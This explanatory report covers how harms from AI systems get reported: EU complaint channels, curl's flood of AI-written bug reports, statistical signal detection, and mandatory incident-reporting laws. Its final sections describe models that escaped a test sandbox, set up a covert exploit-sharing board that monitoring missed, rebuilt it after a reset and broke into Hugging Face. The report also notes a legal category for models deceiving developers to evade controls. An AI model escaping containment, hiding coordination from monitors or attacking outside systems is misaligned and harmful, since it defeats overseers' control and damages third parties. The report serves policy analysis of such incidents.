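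The reporter should hear back at least twice, once when a person has read the report and again when staff have reached a decision. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen the report, and the team gives its reasons if it rejects the report. These replies take time, but a reporter who learns why a report was rejected can supply what was missing.

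Reports often contain health details, private conversations or the names of other people. Intake staff need the whole report, but engineers fixing a fault may need only the faulty exchange. Before submitting a report, people should know who will read it, how long the recipient will keep it, and whether the company they are complaining about will see their name.

### The AI Office's three routes

People outside the AI Office can report breaches of the AI Act to it in three ways. All three have been open since the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though the whistleblower tool launched earlier, on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

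| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Names | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches that involve AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision | Required | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | Required | The same |
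| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a model provider, or to a provider of AI systems the office supervises | Breaches of the Act, including the model rules | Optional | Receipt within 7 working days, a decision on remit within 14, and feedback normally within three months |

The complaint tool has a narrow scope, although it looks like the public's route for making reports. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, it mainly covers two groups of AI systems. The first is systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or a company in the same group also developed the underlying model. The second is systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers, such as Instagram or Google Search.

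The tool also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these articles require technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

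A ChatGPT user can therefore use the public tool to complain that the chatbot hid that it was an AI, but not to complain that OpenAI failed to report a serious incident. The user can't take the second complaint to the other channels either, because the downstream channel is for companies and the whistleblower tool is for insiders.

The restriction is defensible because few members of the public can tell whether a company's technical documentation is complete, and an open channel might fill up with general objections to AI. This argument is weaker for serious incidents and systemic risks, because the people harmed may be the first to know. The AI Office could let the public submit evidence of harm and have its own staff decide which article, if any, a company has broken.

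In the housing example, the software firm built its chatbot on another company's model, so the AI Office's public tool would not cover the applicant's complaint. She would instead complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market. Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act file a complaint. She would need to allege a breach as well as a harm. That may be hard for now because lawmakers have pushed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems back to 2027, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

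The software firm could use the downstream channel if the laboratory had withheld information about the model. An engineer at the laboratory could use the whistleblower tool, but the caseworker who noticed the bad summaries probably could not, because she works for neither a model provider nor a company under the AI Office's direct supervision.

### Why people stay silent

Some people don't report problems because they don't know they are dealing with AI, and the AI Act now addresses this. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry labels (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These rules help people who talk to a chatbot or watch a fake video, but not the applicant, who receives a letter from a caseworker and never sees the chatbot.

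A housing office that uses AI in its decisions could say so on each decision letter and include a case reference and an address for complaints. The reference would also help an investigator find the right log. Some people would blame the AI for decisions it had not affected, but staff could rule out many of those cases by checking the file. Because staff can check, a complaint form should accept "don't know" as an answer to whether AI was involved.

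Fear of reprisal is harder to remove. Employees who use the whistleblower tool have had legal protection since 2 August 2026. Before then, they relied mainly on confidentiality because the EU's whistleblower directive did not automatically cover breaches of the AI Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

Downstream providers have less protection. A small firm that complains about its model supplier must sign the form. According to PPC Land's account of the privacy terms, other Commission departments, national authorities and outside experts may see the file, and so may the supplier, which has a right to defend itself. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the case.

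The supplier's right of defence is a good reason to disclose evidence before a penalty, but not before anyone has decided to investigate. The AI Office could accept a confidential tip from a downstream provider, look for the same fault elsewhere, and ask for a signed complaint only if it needed the provider's evidence. Article 85 also lets public interest groups complain, so one could do so in place of the applicant, who may worry about angering the office that allocates housing.

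People also give up when they hear nothing back about their reports. The whistleblower tool has deadlines for replies, but the European Commission describes none for the complaint tool. Article 85 only requires national authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work, following their own procedures. A fixed deadline for a first decision would help, as would regularly publishing how many complaints were received, passed on and closed.

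Some reports get lost because they go to the wrong office. The AI Office may forward a complaint to a national authority only if the complainant has already agreed, so the form should ask for that consent at the start. Reports can also get lost in email, which is why the curl project refuses vulnerability reports sent that way. The AI Office's downstream channel uses email but gives each complaint a reference number.

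### Campaigns and floods

A competitor or political group can organise thousands of similar complaints to make a minor fault look like a crisis. But people who have suffered the same harm may also organise and share a template because it is easier than writing from scratch, so discarding every similar complaint would discard theirs too.

Editors of the AI Incident Database attach all reports of one event to a single record, so ten articles about one accident count as one incident. A regulator could likewise group complaints by event and ask each complainant for a detail that a template would not contain, such as the date of a conversation or a case number. It would then count a thousand complaints about one widely shared screenshot as a single event, but would have reason to investigate quickly if it received a thousand complaints with different case numbers.

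The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, and during 2025 false reports written with AI overwhelmed its small team. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked only to a degree. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

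The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the volume kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, estimated that reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers confirmed about 15% to 16% of the reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. The end of payments may have discouraged some careless reporters. Better AI tools probably explain more of the change, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

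Accurate reports were harder for the curl team to manage than false ones, because the team could not dismiss them. According to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*, the project stopped taking vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, records that about ten new reports a day arrived during one bad stretch in October.

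Many of these reports describe real but trivial faults. In November, an automated scan that Anthropic ran at curl's request reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it described.

The project now handles reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them, and keeps only the more serious ones private. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable. He also wants reporters to start with a short explanation in their own words, because AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines.

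Some of this would not work for complaints about harm from AI. A regulator cannot publish an applicant's medical details so that volunteers can help assess them. A ban on AI-written complaints would be unenforceable, and it would be unfair to people who may need a chatbot to complain because their command of the official language is poor.

The most useful part of curl's experience is the demand for proof that someone else can check. Security researchers can send a short program that triggers the flaw. A chatbot user can send a link to the conversation, which the provider can compare with its logs. Someone could still provoke a bad answer and report it, but the log would also show the prompts that led to it. For harm outside the product, a decision letter with a case number could serve as proof.

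## Telling a real pattern from noise in user reports

The number of complaints about a chatbot does not show how common a harm is, even if every complaint is genuine and describes a different event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm.

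### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a model with 10 million users and 100 reports about another with 1 million. The second model has fewer reports but a higher rate, at 10 per 100,000 users compared with 2 per 100,000 for the first.

These rates still measure only how often people report harm. If one in ten harmed users reports it for the first model, and half do for the second, both models harm 20 people in 100,000. A product popular with programmers, who are used to filing bug reports, could easily look worse than one popular with teenagers.

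Outsiders often don't know how many people use a model, so they can't work out the rate of reports per user. Providers have this number, and tools that count conversations without exposing them could supply a more specific denominator, such as the number of conversations about medication.

A systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. Even serious reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, however, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

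The share of drug reactions that people report can range from 4% to over 70%, even for similar reactions, so no single correction can turn report counts into case counts. Multiplying every count by about 17, for example, would work only if people always reported 6% of cases. The share may be lower still for chatbots, because doctors are trained to look for drug reactions and few people have a similar role for chatbot conversations.

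Duplicates inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news-based monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Only one and three cases, respectively, remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, the number of entries instead understated the harm. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, mostly because two entries covered very large groups of cases. One of these was based on OpenAI's own statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

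Publicity also affects which harms come to light. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was well suited to going viral because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny screenshots. The update was rolled back. Around the same time, Reddit users described people close to them who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but did not lead to a similar rollback. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that the delusions were probably harder to fix, but they also suspect that individual stories put less pressure on the company than many similar posts.

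Social media can still show when something changes. Posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on ChatGPT's Reddit forum grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an analyst could have seen this almost as it happened. But without usage data, the analyst could not have known how many people used ChatGPT for these purposes or whether the new model caused the increase.

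### Comparing products without counting their users

Drug regulators have a partial solution for when they don't know how many people use a product. The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the kinds of harm people report rather than the number of reports. It is the share of a product's reports that concern one kind of harm, divided by the same share for all other products.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one model, of which 40 concern self-harm, and 5,000 reports about other models, of which 50 concern self-harm. Self-harm accounts for 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, a ratio of 4. The regulator can calculate this without knowing how many people use each model. If the first model's users are more likely to report problems of every kind, the ratio stays the same because the 40 and the 1,000 increase in proportion. In drug safety, a common trigger for a closer look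 is a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three cases and a statistical check against chance.

Several things could produce a ratio of 4 without any extra harm:

- **News coverage.** A lawsuit over a suicide could prompt users of that model to report old conversations, while users of other models with similar experiences stay silent.
- **Duplicates.** If 30 of the 40 reports describe the same event, counting it once leaves 11 self-harm reports out of 971, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.
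- **Few other complaints.** If the model also had a billing fault that drew 3,000 more reports, self-harm would make up 40 of 4,000 reports and the ratio would be 1. A product that rarely annoys people can therefore look dangerous.
- **Different users.** A model sold as a companion may attract more people who are already in crisis, even if it answers them as well as any other model would.
- **The form.** One provider may offer "self-harm" as a category on its report form while others leave users to describe the problem in their own words.

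The ratio can also miss real harm. If every model handled self-harm equally badly, each would have a ratio of about 1.

### Testing whether one group suffers more harm

A product can be safe for most people and still harm one group badly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for finding such groups that uses only reports and the make-up of the user base. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If young men make up 10% of users and 25% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The test flags a group when the evidence shows that this factor exceeds a threshold set by the analyst.

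Over-representation may only mean that a group complains more readily. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that the person suffers the harm. They count false reports as well as true ones. The following relation then holds for any group:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average report-to-incidence ratio)

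*Relative risk* is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average for all users. An analyst cannot see the relative risk or how the group's report-to-incidence ratio compares with the average, but may be willing to put an upper limit on the second. In the paper's example, the analyst assumes that no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. If the test then shows that a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, which means the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

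Reports arrive one at a time, and whoever runs the database will want to act as soon as a pattern appears. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because it limits false alarms to, say, 5% only for a single look at the data. An analyst who repeats the test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often the analyst looks. Vaccine monitors already use sequential methods, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues cite evidence in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that these methods made the US Vaccine Safety Datalink faster and better at detecting signals.

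One of the sequential tests that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new report will come from the group, at odds that keep the stake from growing on average if the group is at or below the threshold. If the threshold corresponds to 17.5% of reports and the analyst bets at half strength, a report from the group multiplies the stake by about 1.41, and any other report multiplies it by about 0.91. A large stake is therefore strong evidence that the group exceeds the threshold.

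The test must also account for the number of groups, because chance is more likely to make one of 29 groups stand out than one of two. With 29 groups, the analyst flags one only when the stake reaches 290, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. This higher threshold delays detection only slightly.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination, taken from the US vaccine database. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set the threshold at 2. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. In real life, doctors would first have had to raise the suspicion through case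 reports, because the test can identify who suffers a known harm but cannot discover a new kind of harm.

The second trial used 2019 US mortgage applications to three of the largest lenders. The harm was being rejected despite having a healthy level of debt. Since no reports existed, Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about which of the 183,000 rejected applicants would complain. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports, for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

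| Who is most likely to report | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy debt levels | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (no alarm in 1 of 100 runs) | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with the worst debt levels | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

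The flagged groups did suffer more harm, even when most complaints came from people the lenders had better reasons to reject. But the formal guarantee failed in that case. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so a threshold of 1.8 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 0.67, which is not evidence of extra harm. An analyst with only the reports would not have known this. A higher threshold gives more protection against such errors but can require many times more reports.

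### Why chatbots are harder

A vaccine programme has a rough count of the young men it has vaccinated, but a chatbot provider may not know its users' age or health, and people can share an account or have several.

It is also hard to put an upper limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups. People whose delusions a chatbot is encouraging may be the least likely to complain about it. If they suffer harm twice as often as average but file a third as many reports per incident, they will make up a smaller share of reports than of users, and the test will miss them.

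Harm from a chatbot can be harder to confirm than myocarditis, which doctors can diagnose. People may disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion over six weeks of conversation. Chatbot reports can also come in bursts, while the basic version of the test treats each report as independent of the last. Dai and colleagues say analysts can replace this assumption, but doing so would require a realistic model of how one viral screenshot leads to hundreds of reports.

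The test cannot detect a fault that harms everyone equally, because it compares each group with the average. The GPT-4o update seems to have affected all kinds of users, so no age group or sex would necessarily have stood out.

A provider could compare reports across versions of a model as well as across demographic groups, much as Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine. It knows what share of conversations each version handled, and if it assigns versions at random, users of each should be about equally willing to report a problem. If a new version handled 10% of conversations but drew 30% of the reports, the provider would have a good reason to stop the rollout.

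The method could also suit the housing office from the earlier example, which has every applicant on file. Suppose disabled people make up 12% of applicants but file 30% of complaints, 2.5 times their share. If the office assumes that their report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.5 times the average, it can conclude that they receive wrong decisions at least 1.67 times (2.5 / 1.5) as often as the average applicant, provided there are enough complaints to rule out chance.

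### What medical-device reports miss

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions linked to their medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 devices that use AI to 943 of these reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most of the reports were about a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn that these two products are not necessarily worse than others, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

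The reports were incomplete. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked a date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Each of these details was missing more often than in reports on other devices. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both cases nothing in the text suggested that the device was to blame. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

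Better forms would fix only part of this, because some AI faults can't be detected from any single patient's report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease. If only 30 of them have it, the device is badly wrong. But a healthy patient who was told 80% has no clear error to report, since about one in five such patients would be healthy even if the prediction were accurate.

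*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had adverse events reported against them and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rates could mean AI devices are safer, or that people are worse at noticing their failures.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 903 AI devices against the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report or notice for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. Reports and notices were still informative, since 27% of the devices with at least one had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Some of that difference is expected, because manufacturers issue the European notices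 to announce corrective action.

Someone also has to look for patterns across the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in its database, although academics have found worrying patterns there. The US vaccine database has helped reveal many side effects because its staff look for unusual frequencies across all the reports.

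### Two ways to read AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have the same problems as other collections of reports, and most of their cases come from the news. Two proposals from 2026 use methods from epidemiology to learn more from these databases.

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question, such as how many conversations about suicide in a given year ended with a chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. They then estimate the total opportunities for harm, which they call *exposure*, and the total harm in each of two periods. They assign a category based on the direction in which these totals change.

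| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Measures for those still at risk |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Keep the current strategy |

If the data are too weak, the answer is "unclassifiable". This is useful in itself, because it shows where somebody needs to collect more.

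Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot users' conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations with a bad response grew by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend is categorised as "mitigating". When the researchers allowed for errors in their estimates, the probability was 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

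The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. No public count of these conversations exists, so Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from averaging, weighted by use, the failure rates they derived from what OpenAI published about its successive models. OpenAI measured those rates on difficult conversations, so the totals for harm may be much too high. The incident databases barely affected the result. Averages also hide differences between groups, so teenagers on companion apps could be worse off while the overall rate improves. Comparing whole years would miss a brief episode such as the GPT-4o update. When the researchers tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either.

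*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places each type of harm in one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm keeps occurring at a fairly stable rate, which stays high in the unmitigated phase and is lower in the mitigated one. The paper's statistical method tries to correct the counts for late reporting, growth in use and media attention before assigning a phase.

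One study compared the AI Incident Database's record of self-driving car incidents with official reports from California, where companies must report every crash during testing. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database's monthly counts barely tracked the official ones, with a correlation of 0.123. The phases derived from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database listed no self-driving car incidents in over half the months, while companies reported at least one crash to the state every month. Crashes are visible and journalists follow self-driving cars closely, so news-based counts of less visible harms may be even less reliable.

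Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. They show how someone could infer from the incident reports when the companies Waymo and Cruise expanded or withdrew. But they made these inferences themselves and had also analysed the official crash data. They have not shown that independent experts would reach the same answers.

Their study of deepfakes had no official record to compare with. After corrections, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022 and stay high for 43 months, while raw counts surged only in 2023. The jump still appeared when the researchers varied their settings. But they measured exposure by counting the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake tools, which is a crude guide to how many people make deepfakes. Under their standard rules, the latest period also counted as "endemic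 and mitigated", but they changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk.

### What a signal justifies

In drug safety, a *signal* is a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a cause. A ratio of 4 for self-harm would justify checking for duplicates, asking the provider how many conversations concern self-harm, and reviewing the logs of the reported conversations, which the regulator should ask the provider to preserve straight away. A fine, or a claim that the model is four times as dangerous as its competitors, would need further evidence from the investigation, such as logs that show what the model wrote and tests that reproduce the fault.

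The worse the possible harm, the less evidence is needed to act. Babic and colleagues mention a hospital monitoring platform with only two reports, both about emergency alerts that had failed to reach staff. Two such reports are enough to justify an investigation, whatever the ratio. Weak evidence can also justify a step that is easy to reverse, such as pausing an update, but a permanent ban should require proof.

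Anyone who publishes a signal should state what remains uncertain about it. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database declared in a blog post that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a Guardian headline presented this as a study's finding. Such coverage can prompt more reports, which then look like confirmation.

A lack of reports does not justify calling a product safe unless there is evidence that people harmed by it would have noticed the harm, known where to report it and done so.

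## Incidents that providers must report to regulators

Some lawmakers require providers, which usually know most about what their models did, to report the most serious incidents. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California has since added one, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. A provider that discovers an accident has to work out whether any of these laws cover it, whom to tell and how quickly.

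### Which events count

In the EU, reporting duties depend on what the company provides. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's class for products in sensitive areas such as recruitment or public benefits, report to national market surveillance authorities.

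The Act has a single definition of a *serious incident*, which Sidhu and colleagues set beside those of other laws. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
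- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has criticised this definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) points out in draft guidelines on Article 73 that the Act does not define "incident" either.

The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person made the final decision. In the housing example, a caseworker ranked the applicant based on a summary that left out a disability. The software firm would have to judge whether the error led to a breach of an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, and its engineers could hardly decide that alone.

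Even if the answer were yes, it would not have to report the case yet. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Until then, the EU's reporting duty for AI falls mainly on companies that develop the most capable models, and the Act does not require incident reports for most products that make or shape decisions about people.

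California's SB 53 uses a different term, *critical safety incident*, for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

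The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Of the bill's incident categories, only deception can apply before anyone is harmed. The same committee (2025) recorded that late amendments had limited some of the other categories to events that result in harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with essentially the same definition. New York and Illinois both set a shorter deadline than California (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The table compares the main duties. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

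| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not covered |
| Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Signatories track them but need not report each one |
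| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception |
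| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A new state office | 72 hours | As in California |

The Code sets deadlines in days for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". It also names cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

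These deadlines generally start when the provider learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. Under Article 73, the deadline starts only once the provider has also established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). An unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline, because the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

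Other laws can apply to the same event. If an AI agent gains access to personal data, EU data protection law may require the organisation responsible for the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that this applies even if no human attacker caused the breach.

### What California has received

A report under California's SB 53 must give the date and nature of the incident, but it is exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A public records request would therefore not reveal whether the state had received any reports. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

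There may be few incident reports to see. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no known case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the legal threshold for reporting in the United States. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that state lawmakers found it "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law at all.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

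An incident that began at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested these definitions. The company was measuring how well its models, including one not yet released, could hack when run without the safeguards it puts on its public products. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models pursued the test's narrow goal to extremes and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions.

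The attack exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, then reached internal data and service credentials and involved thousands of actions across the company's servers, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026).

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. Copies of a model had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a shared message board, where one copy would post a working exploit and others would reuse it. The monitoring that should have caught this missed it, and OpenAI discovered the problem only about two months later, when unusually heavy model traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and fixed the vulnerabilities, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually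 led to the break-in.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's disclosure, so a duty to report that starts when the provider learns of an incident would not have produced an earlier report. OpenAI later published a technical report, let the evaluation group METR investigate, and notified the AI Office. The AI Office found the information it received insufficient and sent further questions.

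GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising, because SB 53 mostly limits mandatory reporting to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe, and this was a computer break-in that physically hurt nobody.

### Did the AI Act require a report?

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required the incident to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Whether they are right depends on whether the Act covered the models and whether the damage was serious enough.

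The main obstacle to coverage is the EU AI Act's exemption for research. Under Recital 25, the Act's rules should not apply to product-oriented testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, an analyst at the think tank cep, concludes from this that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, since the evaluation was internal and the affected model was unreleased. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

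But the attack also involved other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out. The exemption covers the period before release, so it seems unlikely to apply to a released model. This seems the better argument for a duty to report, though its strength depends on how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the attack.

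The Commission has a broader theory that does not depend on which model did what. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. In the Euronews report, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Bertuzzi (2026) adds that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The theory makes practical sense, because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one. It is harder to reconcile with the text of the Act, which refers to models that a company has placed on the market or put into service.

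Whether the damage meets the Act's definition of a serious incident is also debatable. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working, so the most likely category is serious harm to property. The OECD's incident monitor classes the break-in as direct harm to property, but its definition does not require the harm to be serious, as the Act's does. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the attack. They note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, also names such breaches.

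A slightly different event could easily fall outside the reporting duty. Suppose only an unreleased model had broken out, and it had entered an outside company's servers without damaging anything. The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol would no longer apply, and a provider could reasonably claim that no serious harm had occurred. The AI Office would have to rely on the Commission's theory about escaped models and on non-binding guidelines. Yet the containment failure would be just as informative as the one in July.

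OpenAI has already treated some events as below the threshold for reporting. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, according to independent security researchers who published their findings in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

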